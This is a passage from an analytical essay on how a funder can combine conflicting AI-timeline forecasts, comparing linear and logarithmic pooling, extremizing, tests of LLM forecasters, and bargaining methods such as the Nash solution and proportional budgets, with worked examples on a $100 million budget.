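The logarithmic pool again did best, but the weights mattered about twice as much as the choice of pool, and the worst pool with recency weights beat the best one without them. Metaculus's own prediction, which also took account of forecasters' track records, did better still, scoring 0.110 on a somewhat smaller set of questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) similarly kept only the latest 40% of forecasts on each question, gave less weight to the older ones among those, and adjusted for skill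 and miscalibration.

Recent forecasts are better mainly because they use newer information. For a funder, this means asking all its advisers for updated forecasts at the same time. A timeline from August 2026 predates METR's November report. Averaging it with one from December would mix a disagreement about AI with a difference in what the two advisers had read.

Much of the logarithmic pool's lead may also come from giving more extreme probabilities than the linear pool, which helps when a crowd is too cautious. A rerun on 899 Metaculus questions tested this by extremizing each pool by roughly the power that worked best for it. With recency weights, the gap between the pools shrank from 0.006 to 0.001.

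Newer results differ on which average works best. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) studied several seasons of human forecasting tournaments and found that the median generally beat the mean, which is consistent with outliers affecting the median less. With only two camps, the median and the mean are the same.

### Tests on AI forecasters

Large language models have made it inexpensive to collect forecasts on hundreds of questions from many forecasters at once. Averaging several forecasts by one system improves accuracy, although the benefit of each extra forecast shrinks after the first few. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140 and their median 0.1138 (lower is better), both substantially better than a single forecast picked at random. Adding an AI "supervisor" that investigated the disagreements and tried to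 resolve them improved substantially on the simple mean. This gives a funder some reason to find out which facts its advisers disagree about before averaging their forecasts.

Averaging different models can go badly. Douven asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. His main comparison used 94 questions that were resolved after every model's training data ended, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. The linear pool scored 0.313, the median 0.343, and the logarithmic pool was worse than both. All three did worse than a forecast of 50% on every question. The models were often confident and wrong, so the logarithmic pool's tendency towards extreme forecasts, which helped with cautious human crowds, probably hurt it here.

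Douven also combined the forecasts using logistic regression, with weights fitted to the models' record on 160 earlier questions. This lowered the score to 0.241, just better than a constant forecast of 50%. The weights were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy. They tended to be larger for models whose errors were unlike the others' errors, and nine of the 15 were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast. On the full set of 208 questions, the prediction market's price at the latest training cutoff scored 0.132, about half the error of the models' average.

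A larger test gives a better picture of what fitted weights can do. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, divided 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and formed 1,121 pairs, always leaving out the best forecaster in the group. They fitted weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. Here is how often each pool did at least as well as forecasters on their own:

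| | Matched or beat the group's best forecaster | Matched or beat both members of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6% | 66% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 5% | 61% |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28% | 96% |
| Logarithmic pool, fitted weights | 7% | 91% |

With equal weights, the two pools performed about equally well. The fitted linear pool did much better, partly because its weights didn't have to add up to one. If both members of a pair tended to give probabilities that were too high, the weights could scale them down. The paper's main result is that a weaker pair equalled or beat the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. This slightly overstates how well weaker pairs do, because it counts the best pair in each group, chosen after the test. Going from two forecasters to five added little.

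Adding a forecaster who makes different mistakes helps more. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team included Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own. Dropping it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. They gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking of these effects is more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

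*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested predictions about new ventures and found that most pools did worse than the best single model. That model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. Pools of the top three models, all 20 models, the humans, and everyone together had lower correlations. Only the pool of the two best models did better, at 0.77, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. When one forecaster is much better than the rest and the funder can tell which, averaging fails to use that knowledge.

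Fitted weights need a long record. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) note in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* that the simple mean is often hard to beat and that weights based on short histories are unstable. Their method combines past accuracy with a penalty for being far from the current consensus, and it beat the alternatives on Walmart sales and economic forecasts. But two equally weighted timeline camps are equally far from their average, so the penalty wouldn't help the funder decide which to trust.

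### Why averages are too cautious, and when to correct them

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself, unless the forecasts are identical or one of them gets all the weight.

Suppose two advisers assess a long series of claims, half of them true. One always finds the answer and says 0% or 100%. The other knows nothing and always says 50%. Both are calibrated. Their average is 75% for every true claim and 25% for every false one. It is underconfident because half its weight goes to the adviser who knows nothing.

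The same thing happens in milder form whenever calibrated advisers differ. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecast. The linear pool's covariance with the outcome is therefore the weighted average of the advisers' variances. But the pool's variance is smaller than that average, because the advisers' differences partly cancel out. The slope of the line that best predicts outcomes from the pooled forecast is the covariance divided by the pool's variance, so it must be greater than one. On that line, when the pooled forecast is ten percentage points above the base rate (the overall frequency of such events), the event's probability is more than ten points above it.

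Extremizing is meant to undo this. The simplest version raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than one. With d = 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so a forecast of 75% becomes 90%. Ranjan and Gneiting instead adjust the linear pool with a flexible curve fitted to past results, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends their method to whole distributions, such as AI timelines.

The power d is hard to choose. According to the blog post *Aggregating forecasts*, the value that gave Satopää and colleagues the best Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921. In the running example, the logarithmic pool is 40%. Setting d to 1.161 would lower it to 38%, and 3.921 would lower it to 17%, so the fast programme could get anything from $28 million down to $4 million.

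A value of d that worked on past questions can also fail on later ones. By Metaculus's measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident from then until the informal analysis. Anyone who had fitted d to the early questions would have overcorrected on the later ones. The penalty for overcorrecting can be large. With d = 2.5, a forecast of 85% becomes 99%, and if the event doesn't happen, the log score worsens from 1.9 to 4.3.

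Raising the odds to a power also pushes forecasts away from 50%, whereas the argument above is about their distance from the base rate. On Metaculus, where 36% of the questions resolved "yes", pushing forecasts away from 36% gave a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for pushing them away from 50%, although the analyst knew the 36% only in hindsight. For AI timelines, the direction of the correction depends on the starting point. With d = 1.5, moving the 40% pool away from 50% gives 35%, and the fast programme gets $23 million. If the camps started from a shared prior of 10%, moving the pool away from 10% gives 62%, and the programme gets $73 million. Since the camps probably never had a shared prior, there is little reason to use either correction.

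Extremizing makes sense when forecasters are calibrated and have different information. When they are overconfident, the linear pool partly corrects their overconfidence, and extremizing undoes that correction.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Recent AI forecasts give more reason to worry about overconfidence than about excessive caution. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Participants underestimated progress on several other benchmarks too.

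Pooling would barely have helped here. The average of 2.3% and 8.6% is about 5.5%, which has a Brier score of 0.89, almost the same as the average of the two groups' scores. An average always lies between the forecasts it combines, so it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

The *AI 2027* scenario was wrong in the opposite direction, since progress in its first year was slower than it described. That counts less against its writers than a bad probability estimate would, because a scenario describes only one of many possible paths. METR's November report then suggested that progress had been faster than the AI Futures Project's own model predicted, so forecasters with short timelines have both overestimated and underestimated progress within two years.

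Pooling helps most when forecasters err on opposite sides. The average of *AI 2027*'s forecasts for 2025 and the sceptics' would probably have been closer to the truth than either. This is the best evidence from the field of AI that a funder should pool forecasts, although it comes from only a few comparisons.

Metaculus's dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later over the years. These changes aren't necessarily mistakes. If a forecaster uses evidence well, nobody can predict from her current forecast whether her probability that general AI will arrive by a fixed date will next go up or down. A long drift in one direction would be more worrying, because it would suggest that she could have predicted it.

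### Can this record settle the weights?

Transformative AI will arrive at most once. If the funder starts with equal weights and AI arrives within five years, Bayes' rule raises the short camp's weight to 89%. If it doesn't, the long camp's weight rises to 82%. Either result would be strong evidence, but the funder will have spent the $100 million by then.

In the meantime, the funder can score the camps on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark results. Because the answers are related, these questions provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose that on each of ten questions, the short camp gave the actual outcome a 60% probability and the long camp gave it 40%. If the questions were independent, the evidence would favour the short camp by (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If all ten answers depended on whether one new training method worked, the questions would count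 as one, and the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1. Most AI benchmarks rise together when a better model comes out, so the true ratio is probably much closer to 1.5 to 1.

Differing definitions and unmet conditions also make it harder to tell which forecasts were right. If the camps use different thresholds, both could claim to have been right about the same events. If somebody deliberately slows AI down, there will be no fair way to score forecasts that assumed nobody would.

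Peng and colleagues split each group's questions at random, so they tested the weights on the same kind of questions they had used to fit them. Douven's later questions were a harder test, but they still resolved within months of the earlier ones. The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither experiment shows that people who are good at predicting next year are good at predicting the 2040s. They may not be, because two people can agree about next year's models but disagree completely about whether AI will speed up its own development.

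Even with a longer record, a funder would need to trust the advisers more to use the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if an expert can give a near-zero probability to something that happens, no method of learning weights for this pool is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best weights chosen in hindsight. They prove that such a guarantee is possible if the experts are calibrated, or at least never understate a probability by more than some constant factor. Nobody has shown that either timeline camp meets that condition over decades.

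The record therefore justifies a small change in the weights. If the funder gave the short camp 60% of the weight because sceptics have lately done worse, the linear pool would rise from 45% to 52%, and the fast programme's budget would rise from $40 million to $54 million. A weight of 90% would require much better evidence than anyone has.

### Judging advice instead of predictions

Bargaining doesn't produce a probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score. But it arguably makes better use of what each camp knows. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who favours giving each worldview a share of the budget, thinks a funder should care about how good a worldview's advice is and treat its predictions only as a proxy for that. An overconfident worldview may still rank the funder's options correctly.

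Suppose that in the running example the right probability of early arrival is 80%, but the short camp says 95%. Its expected Brier score is 14% worse than if it had said 80%, and its expected log score is 28% worse. The camp would put nearly $100 million into the fast programme instead of $94 million, which would reduce the expected value of the budget by less than 2%. A funder who sharply cut the camp's weight for poor calibration would be punishing it for a mistake that hardly affected its advice.

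Overconfidence is harmless when it exaggerates a correct view of which programme should get most of the money, but the timeline camps disagree about which programme that is. If the right probability is 45% and the short-timelines camp says 80%, a funder who follows that camp's advice loses about 20% of the expected value.

Ngo also points out that a view most people reject can lead to valuable neglected opportunities, even if conventional wisdom is right more often. He would therefore give more credit to predictions that were unusual and right about the direction of events than to precisely calibrated ones. That seems reasonable for a funder that can tolerate many failures, but it also makes it easier to reward luck, since among enough people with unusual views, a few will be right by chance.

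Letting the camps keep their own credences also helps keep their opinions independent. Ngo worries that this independence is lost when everyone defers to everyone else. The AI tests give his concern some support, because the most useful additions to a pool were forecasters whose errors differed from the rest. A long camp that moved most of the way towards its rivals' view out of politeness would give the funder less independent information. The funder can still pool the forecasts, provided that it does the averaging itself and doesn't ask the advisers to adopt the result.

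The main difficulty is finding out whose advice was good. Advisers who share a worldview may offer advice on a dozen subjects while the funder acts on only one, and nobody learns what the rejected grants would have achieved. Ngo accepts that advice provides much less data than predictions do. The problem is especially bad for existential risk, where success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen, and most years pass without one whatever the funder does. Even a clear result can mislead. If AI comes in year seven, the slow programme will have proved useful, but based on what anyone knew at the time of the grants, the fast programme may still have deserved most of the money. To judge that, the funder would have to decide what probability was reasonable then, which is what the camps were arguing about.

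## How would the camps bargain over the budget?

The idea of letting rival views bargain comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argued that you can't simply maximise expected value across theories, because according to many of them doing so is sometimes wrong. He suggested instead imagining a parliament, known as a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

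*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. Her other theories forbid pork or count the welfare of animals. Of the 100 delegates who represent her theories, 70 think that only one dish is permissible and that it is not the curry. But no delegate strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it.

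A parliament's decisions depend on its rules. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made the parliament idea precise using the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from economics that selects an agreement based on how much each party would gain from it. They tentatively concluded that maximising expected value across theories was better than bargaining, partly for reasons that also matter to a funder.

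### What changes when the parties disagree about facts

Timeline camps disagree only about facts. The funder can still use the philosophers' formulas by replacing a theory's valuation of an option with a camp's expected value for it, calculated with that camp's own credence. But some of the reasons for using the formulas no longer apply.

One attraction of bargaining between moral theories is that nobody has to compare their units. Deciding how much welfare would make up for one broken promise is hard, and the Nash solution doesn't require it. The two camps, however, already measure good in the same unit, so the funder could simply add up their values, which is in effect what linear pooling does.

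Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives another reason to treat facts and values differently. Someone betting on hundreds of rolls of a die will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value, because the luck averages out. Moral uncertainty doesn't average out, since a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice like it. Lloyd defends dividing money in proportion to credence when the uncertainty is moral, but thinks doing the same looks like a bias when the uncertainty is about facts. For example, investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, but put four-fifths into stocks when offered four stock funds and one bond fund.

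Disagreements about timelines fall somewhere in between. The question is factual, but transformative AI arrives at most once, so a funder that backs the wrong camp this year has probably backed it every other year too.

The best reason for a funder to bargain is that its camps are made up of real people. Charities and communities consist of people who each control some of the resources. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of ways to decide between worldviews, notes that it is odd to imagine the same arrangement within one person, with each of her beliefs controlling part of her behaviour.

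### Dividing the money instead of merging the beliefs

In 2022, Ngo proposed giving each worldview a share of the budget. His proposal covers worldviews of all kinds, including scientific paradigms and the outlooks of individual people. He thinks averaging credences merges worldviews too early. He would first work out a complete policy based on each worldview's beliefs, and then combine only the policies.

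The short camp's 80% comes with many other beliefs, perhaps about which companies will build transformative AI, which laws could pass in time and which researchers could start next month. The long camp has its own set. The funder can use a pooled probability of 45% to decide the size of the fast programme, but that figure is little help in choosing the grants because no adviser holds a set of beliefs that goes with it.

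Ngo admits that policies can be harder to combine than probabilities. If one worldview favours going left and another going right, there may be no good compromise. Budgets are easier to compromise on, because a camp that controls half the money can usually get much more than half the value it would get from controlling all of it. In the running example, an even split of the $100 million gives the short camp 86% of the value it would get from controlling the whole budget, and the long camp 78%.

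One critic thought this was entirely the wrong direction. In his view, most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things, so they seldom conflict. When they do, people should examine the models to find out which one doesn't apply. For timelines, that would mean asking where each camp's assumptions about the causes of AI progress have held before, a question that giving each camp a budget doesn't answer.

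Ngo replied that looking inside the models works better when people can do it, but that they often lack the time or ability. Broad worldviews also clash in their background assumptions. An environmentalist may know little economics and a neoliberal little ecology, but each expects the details to support their own side. Combining the two worldviews soon leads to a contradiction, but the policies they recommend might be almost entirely compatible. The critic answered that limited time doesn't have to stop people from looking inside the models, since a model's central claim can be simpler than its full list of predictions. He thought that if nobody has done that work, it is more accurate to admit that the models contradict each other than to force a resolution. Ngo agreed as far as beliefs were concerned, but pointed out that people sometimes have to act despite the contradiction.

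By the end the two nearly agreed, and a funder can follow the advice of both. It should pay for research into whether AI or spending is driving progress, because the answer would affect every later budget. But the best evidence is partly secret and the grants are due, so it also needs a way to divide the money while the camps still disagree.

### Separate budgets

The simplest procedure is to give each camp a share of the $100 million in proportion to its weight and let it spend that share as it likes. With equal weights, each camp gets $50 million. The short camp wants the fast programme to get about $94 million and knows that the long camp won't contribute, so it spends its whole share there. The long camp wants the fast programme to get only about $1 million. The short camp is already giving it far more than that, so the long camp spends its whole share on the slow programme, and the fast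 programme ends up with $50 million.

The camps need to know each other's plans. If each ignored the other and divided its $50 million in its ideal proportions, the short camp would put $47 million into the fast programme and the long camp would add about $600,000.

A third camp can have more influence than its share of the money suggests. Suppose the funder recognises a middle camp that gives early arrival a 55% chance, and each camp gets a third of the money. The middle camp wants $60 million to go to the fast programme. The short camp has already put in $33 million, so the middle camp adds about $27 million, spends the rest of its share on the slow programme and gets the overall split it wanted. The other two camps can't change this, because each has already spent its whole share on the programme it favours.

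### A lottery over who decides

The funder could also choose one camp at random and let it allocate the whole budget. Each camp's chance of being chosen equals its weight, so here the funder tosses a coin, and the fast programme gets either $94 million or $1 million.

Both camps should dislike the coin toss. Beforehand, the short camp values it at 5.56 (halfway between 8.25 and 2.87) and the long camp at 6.10, while both value an even split at 7.07. Both would rather agree to give the fast programme any amount between about $23 million and $65 million. The toss is therefore most useful as a threat that makes the camps negotiate.

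Newberry and Ord use it this way in the voting system they favour, proportional chances voting. Delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority something. Under ordinary majority voting, a camp with 60% of the delegates could ignore the other 40% and put $94 million into the fast programme.

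The drawback of a lottery is that an option almost nobody supports will occasionally win. Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Imaginary delegates can be unaware of this, but a funder's advisers would notice after the first round. A funder that wants the threat of a lottery to work therefore has to be willing to hold one.

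The camps dislike the lottery because spending has diminishing returns. If value rose linearly with spending, each camp would be indifferent between an even split and a coin toss for the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count a similar result against the Nash solution. When values are linear, a weighted lottery for the whole budget is exactly as good under that solution as a proportional split, and they doubt that people who like to split their donations would agree. The problem doesn't arise in the running example, where value rises with the square root of spending.

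### The Nash bargaining solution

For the Nash solution, the funder first has to decide what would happen if the camps failed to agree. This is the disagreement point. Call its value to the two camps d_S and d_L, and call their values for a proposed split V_S and V_L. The solution is the split that maximises

(V_S − d_S)^w_S × (V_L − d_L)^w_L,

where w_S and w_L are the camps' weights. No camp may end up worse off than at the disagreement point. If the weights are equal, the funder can leave out the exponents and multiply the two gains.

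Suppose that if the camps can't agree, the funder spends nothing, so d_S and d_L are both zero. With x million dollars in the fast programme, the product is

(0.8√x + 0.2√(100 − x)) × (0.1√x + 0.9√(100 − x)).

Multiplying this out gives

0.08x + 0.18(100 − x) + 0.74√(x(100 − x)),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

0.37(100 − 2x) = 0.1√(x(100 − x)).

The solution is x = 43.3, so the fast programme gets about $43 million.

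The fast programme gets less than half because the split matters more to the long camp. When the fast programme has $50 million, moving $1 million of it to the slow programme lowers the budget's value to the short camp by 0.6% and raises it for the long camp by 0.8%, so the product of the two values rises. At $43 million the two percentages are equal and the product stops rising. Each camp then gets 82% of the value it would get from controlling the whole budget.

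Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising this product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms fall steeply near zero, so the formula avoids agreements that leave either side with almost nothing and tends to produce compromises.

A standard assumption behind the Nash solution is that removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference. Suppose a new rule capped the fast programme at $60 million, while failure to agree still meant spending nothing. The fast programme would still get $43 million. Some game theorists object that the short camp should then settle for less, because its best possible outcome is worse. In this case the assumption seems right, because the fast programme wasn't going to get more than $60 million anyway.

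### What happens if the talks fail

The disagreement point matters more than anything else in the formula. Real negotiators already have one, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose one. They considered several candidates, including doing nothing, a lottery over who decides, and the "anti-utopia point", at which every party gets its own worst available outcome. That point is usually impossible in practice. Here it would require giving the whole budget to both the slow programme and the fast one.

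With equal weights, these are the results in the running example:

| If the camps don't agree | Value to the short camp | Value to the long camp | Fast programme under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder spends nothing | 0 | 0 | $43 million |
| Each camp gets its worst split | 2.00 | 1.00 | $48 million |
| A coin toss decides who controls the budget | 5.56 | 6.10 | $43 million |
| Each camp spends its own $50 million | 7.07 | 7.07 | $50 million |
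| The funder repeats an earlier split, with $20 million for the fast programme | 5.37 | 8.50 | $20 million |

As fallbacks, spending nothing and tossing a coin lead to exactly the same bargain because each leaves one camp with the same share of the value of full control as the other. That share is zero if nothing is spent and 67% with a coin toss.

If the default is separate budgets, the camps have nothing to negotiate. Raising the fast programme above $50 million would make the long camp worse off, and lowering it would make the short camp worse off, so one of them would refuse any change. The same is true of any default that spends the whole budget and gives the fast programme between $1 million and $94 million. If the default is to repeat an earlier split of $20 million and $80 million, that split stays in place whatever the camps' weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found something similar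 for bargaining between moral theories. A theory with only 1% credence can determine the outcome if failing to agree would be terrible by the other theory's standards but, by its own, hardly worse than accepting the other theory's preferred option.

Whoever decides what happens if the talks fail may in effect set the budget. A funder should choose this default before the talks begin and explain the choice. Rethink Priorities also asks whether camps should be allowed to extort one another, and how a formal model could forbid it. If nobody gets any money without a deal, a stubborn camp can threaten to block all funding. Separate budgets remove that threat, because each camp can spend its own share without the other's consent.

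### How many camps are there?

If the funder drops the weights and treats every party equally, the split depends on the number of parties. If the long camp divides into two groups with identical views, the formula multiplies the short camp's gain by the square of the long camp's gain. When failure to agree means spending nothing, this cuts the fast programme's funding from $43 million to $28 million.

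The weights prevent this. If each half of the long camp gets half of the camp's weight, the product and the budget stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this an advantage over following the moral theory you find most likely, since under that rule dividing a theory into variants can change what you should do. Splitting a camp doesn't affect separate budgets either, if the two halves share the original $50 million. A funder still has to prevent advisers from inventing new camps to gain money.

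As with pooling, the funder has to choose between counting camps and counting people. Suppose the short camp has one adviser out of ten. Under separate budgets, the fast programme gets $50 million if the funder counts camps and $10 million if it counts people. Under the Nash solution with no spending as the default, the corresponding amounts are $43 million and about $8 million.

### One decision or several?

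Camps can often do better by negotiating over several decisions at once. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), the philosopher Michael Plant compares this to two friends choosing where to eat and drink. One will eat only at vegan restaurants and the other would slightly prefer meat, so they always eat at vegan restaurants, and in return the meat-eater chooses the bar.

Suppose the funder has two grant rounds of $100 million each. In the first it can support the fast programme or a steady programme that is useful whenever AI arrives. In the second it can support the slow programme or the steady one. To keep the sums simple, let value rise in a straight line with spending. A million dollars does 1 unit of good in the fast programme if AI comes early, 1 unit in the slow programme if it comes late, and 0.3 units in the steady programme in either case. The camps' expected values per million dollars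 are:

| | Fast | Slow | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short camp | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Long camp | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The two camps care most about different rounds. In the first, the short camp strongly prefers the fast programme, while the long camp mildly prefers the steady one. In the second, the long camp strongly prefers the slow programme, while the short camp mildly prefers the steady one.

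If the camps divide each round evenly, the fast and slow programmes get $50 million each and the steady programme gets $100 million. Each camp values this at 80. But if the long camp gives way in the first round and the short camp gives way in the second, the fast and slow programmes get $100 million each, and each camp values the result at 100. Lloyd gives a similarly structured example where a deal raises the value to both parties from 750 to 1,100. Deals like this don't depend on when AI arrives, so the camps can carry them out straight away.

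The Nash solution produces this deal only if the funder applies it to both rounds together. If the funder applies it to each round separately, with a coin toss as the default, it divides the money evenly each time and both camps end up with 80.

The result of bargaining can depend on which decisions are grouped together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as one of its most serious problems. They imagine Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her moral theories gives more weight to the donation, and the other to the killing. If she treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 under both theories. If she treats them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk,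 which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both. In principle she should consider every decision of her life at once, but nobody can do that, and any smaller group of decisions seems arbitrary.

Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma and recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to bundle. Plant doesn't think the problem counts against bargaining, because planning is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. The problem seems manageable for a funder, which already has an annual budget and a list of grants. Bundling a year's decisions captures many of the possible trades. Bargaining can also cover things the funder can't divide. A funder can have only one research director, for example, so it might hire someone from the short camp and give the long camp more of the money.

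Trades over longer periods are riskier because the funder may change its mind about which camp is right. Suppose the long camp gives way this year in return for getting its way next year, and the funder then decides that the short camp is probably right. Lloyd thinks that people shouldn't be bound by "the dead hand" of their past credences, so the funder should work out what deal the parties would have made with their new weights. This is reasonable for moral theories, which can't be cheated, but real advisers who had made their concession would feel cheated and would be less likely to make another. A funder that encourages such deals should promise to keep them for a fixed period, even if its opinion of the camps changes.

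### Should a camp's share equal its credence?

Plant and Lloyd both give each moral theory a share of the resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, then let the theories trade. Plant likes that no theory can take over just because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Someone with a tiny credence in a religion that promises to save souls from damnation would give it a tiny part of their money, whereas maximising expected value could require giving it everything.

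Lloyd adds that proportional ownership provides a principled disagreement point. If the parties don't trade, each spends what it owns. He criticises Greaves and Cotton-Barratt for suggesting simply picking a default that leads to satisfactory results.

Lloyd also objects that the Nash solution penalises parties for being averse to risk. In his example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the first theory has diminishing returns to money and the second doesn't, the Nash solution with a lottery as the default gives global health only about half the money. The party representing global health accepts less to avoid the risk of losing the lottery, and Lloyd sees no reason why its aversion to risk should reduce its share.

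The Nash solution similarly favours confident timeline camps. If the short camp said 95% instead of 80%, its share would rise from $43 million to $53 million, assuming that failure to agree meant spending nothing. Under separate budgets, the fast programme would get $50 million either way.

When parties do trade, Lloyd prefers a different way to find the agreement. Each party starts with its favourite among the efficient deals that everyone prefers to the default, then gradually accepts less attractive ones until all accept the same deal. In the running example with a coin toss as the default, the camps start at $23 million and $65 million and meet in the middle, at about $44 million. The Nash solution gives $43 million, so a funder needn't worry much about which method to use.

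Under proportional shares, a camp might oppose research that could reduce its budget. Plant imagines a philanthropist who is 40% confident in one theory and 60% in another, and who suspects that further study would bring her to 50% in each. The second theory's representative would want her to stop studying. But if she expects to end up at 50%, she should move there now. Lloyd argues that each party expects honest research to help it, because each is certain it is right.

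The same holds for the camps, even though neither is certain. Suppose the funder can commission a study that has a 60% chance of finding signs of rapid progress if AI is coming early and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the funder updates the weights by Bayes' rule, each camp expects its own weight to rise from 50% to about 54% on average, because each thinks its own predictions are better. With separate budgets, both camps would expect the $100 million to do about 7.4 units of good after the study, compared with 7.07 without it. Both should therefore want the study if it is cheap and they trust the funder to update fairly.

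One reader raised a more basic objection with Plant, that proportional shares should be a conclusion rather than an assumption. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as bargaining power, and a camp's share of bargaining power need not equal its share of the money. If the funder gave the short camp 60% of the weight, the Nash solution with no spending as the default would put $53 million into the fast programme, while separate budgets would put in $60 million. Plant replied that it seems natural to give a theory 80% of your resources if you are 80% confident in it, though he accepted that the best version of the method is still open.

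The objection seems right, because a 60% chance of being correct doesn't by itself entitle a camp to 60% of the money. Proportional shares are better seen as a fair starting point that advisers can easily understand and that doesn't depend on how well they negotiate. A funder can reasonably choose them for those reasons, but it should then defend them as fair to its advisers, since probability theory doesn't require them.

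## When do pooling and bargaining lead to the same spending?

In the running example, the fast programme gets $40 million under a linear pool with equal weights, $43 million under the Nash solution if failure to agree means spending nothing, and $50 million under separate budgets. These figures are close because, if the camps agree about how good each outcome would be, any bargain that leaves no mutual gains unused is also the plan that a pooling funder would choose with some set of weights.

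### Why an efficient bargain is also a pool

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other available plan is better in the eyes of one camp without being worse in the eyes of another, each judging by its own credences. Suppose a funder maximises a weighted sum of the camps' expected values, λV_S + (1 − λ)V_L, where λ is the weight on the short camp. With x million dollars in the fast programme, the sum is

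(0.8λ + 0.1(1 − λ))√x + (0.2λ + 0.9(1 − λ))√(100 − x).

The first bracket is the linear pool of the camps' credences in early arrival, and the second is the linear pool of their credences in late arrival. So the funder is maximising expected value with the pooled probability

p = 0.8λ + 0.1(1 − λ) = 0.1 + 0.7λ.

This result does not depend on the square roots. An expected value is a sum of probabilities times values, so averaging two camps' expected values is equivalent to averaging their probabilities, provided both camps use the same values. This holds for any number of camps, periods and programmes.

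Conversely, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some sum of this kind. We can plot each plan as a point, with its value to the short camp on the horizontal axis and its value to the long camp on the vertical axis. We then fill in everything below and to the left of those points, which adds only worse options. The Pareto-optimal plans lie along the upper right edge of this region.

Suppose the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Then every point on its edge lies on a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it (the supporting hyperplane theorem). For some λ from 0 to 1, the sum λV_S + (1 − λ)V_L is constant along that line and no higher anywhere else in the region, so the plan at that point maximises the sum. Conversely, if both weights are positive, a plan that maximises the sum must be Pareto-optimal, because any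 plan that was better for one camp and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

Diminishing returns make the region convex in the running example, since a budget halfway between two others gives each camp at least the average of what those two give it. The region may not be convex if the funder can't divide its choices. Suppose it must pick exactly one of three projects. The first is worth 1 if AI comes early and 0 if it comes late, the second is worth 0 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late, and the third is a compromise worth 0.45 either way. The compromise is Pareto-optimal, but a funder that pools forecasts would never choose it, because at any pooled probability one of the other two has an expected value of at least 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this problem by allowing lotteries between options. Both camps value a coin toss between the first two projects at 0.5, so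 the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal.

### What each method implies about the weights

The funder can also work backwards from a budget to the weights that would justify it. The pooled probability that matches a split is p = √x / (√x + √(100 − x)), and the weight on the short camp is λ = (p − 0.1) / 0.7. An even split matches a probability of 50%, which corresponds to a weight of 57% on the short camp. The last column below shows the share of attainable value each budget would lose if the right probability were 45%.

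| How the funder decides | Fast programme | Matching probability | Matching weight on short camp | Loss if 45% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short camp controls everything | $94 million | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Separate, equal budgets | $50 million | 50% | 57% | 0.5% |
| Nash solution; each camp gets its worst split if talks fail | $48 million | 49% | 55% | 0.3% |
| Nash solution; no spending, or a coin toss, if talks fail | $43 million | 47% | 52% | Under 0.1% |
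| Linear pool, equal weights | $40 million | 45% | 50% | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | $31 million | 40% | 43% | 0.5% |
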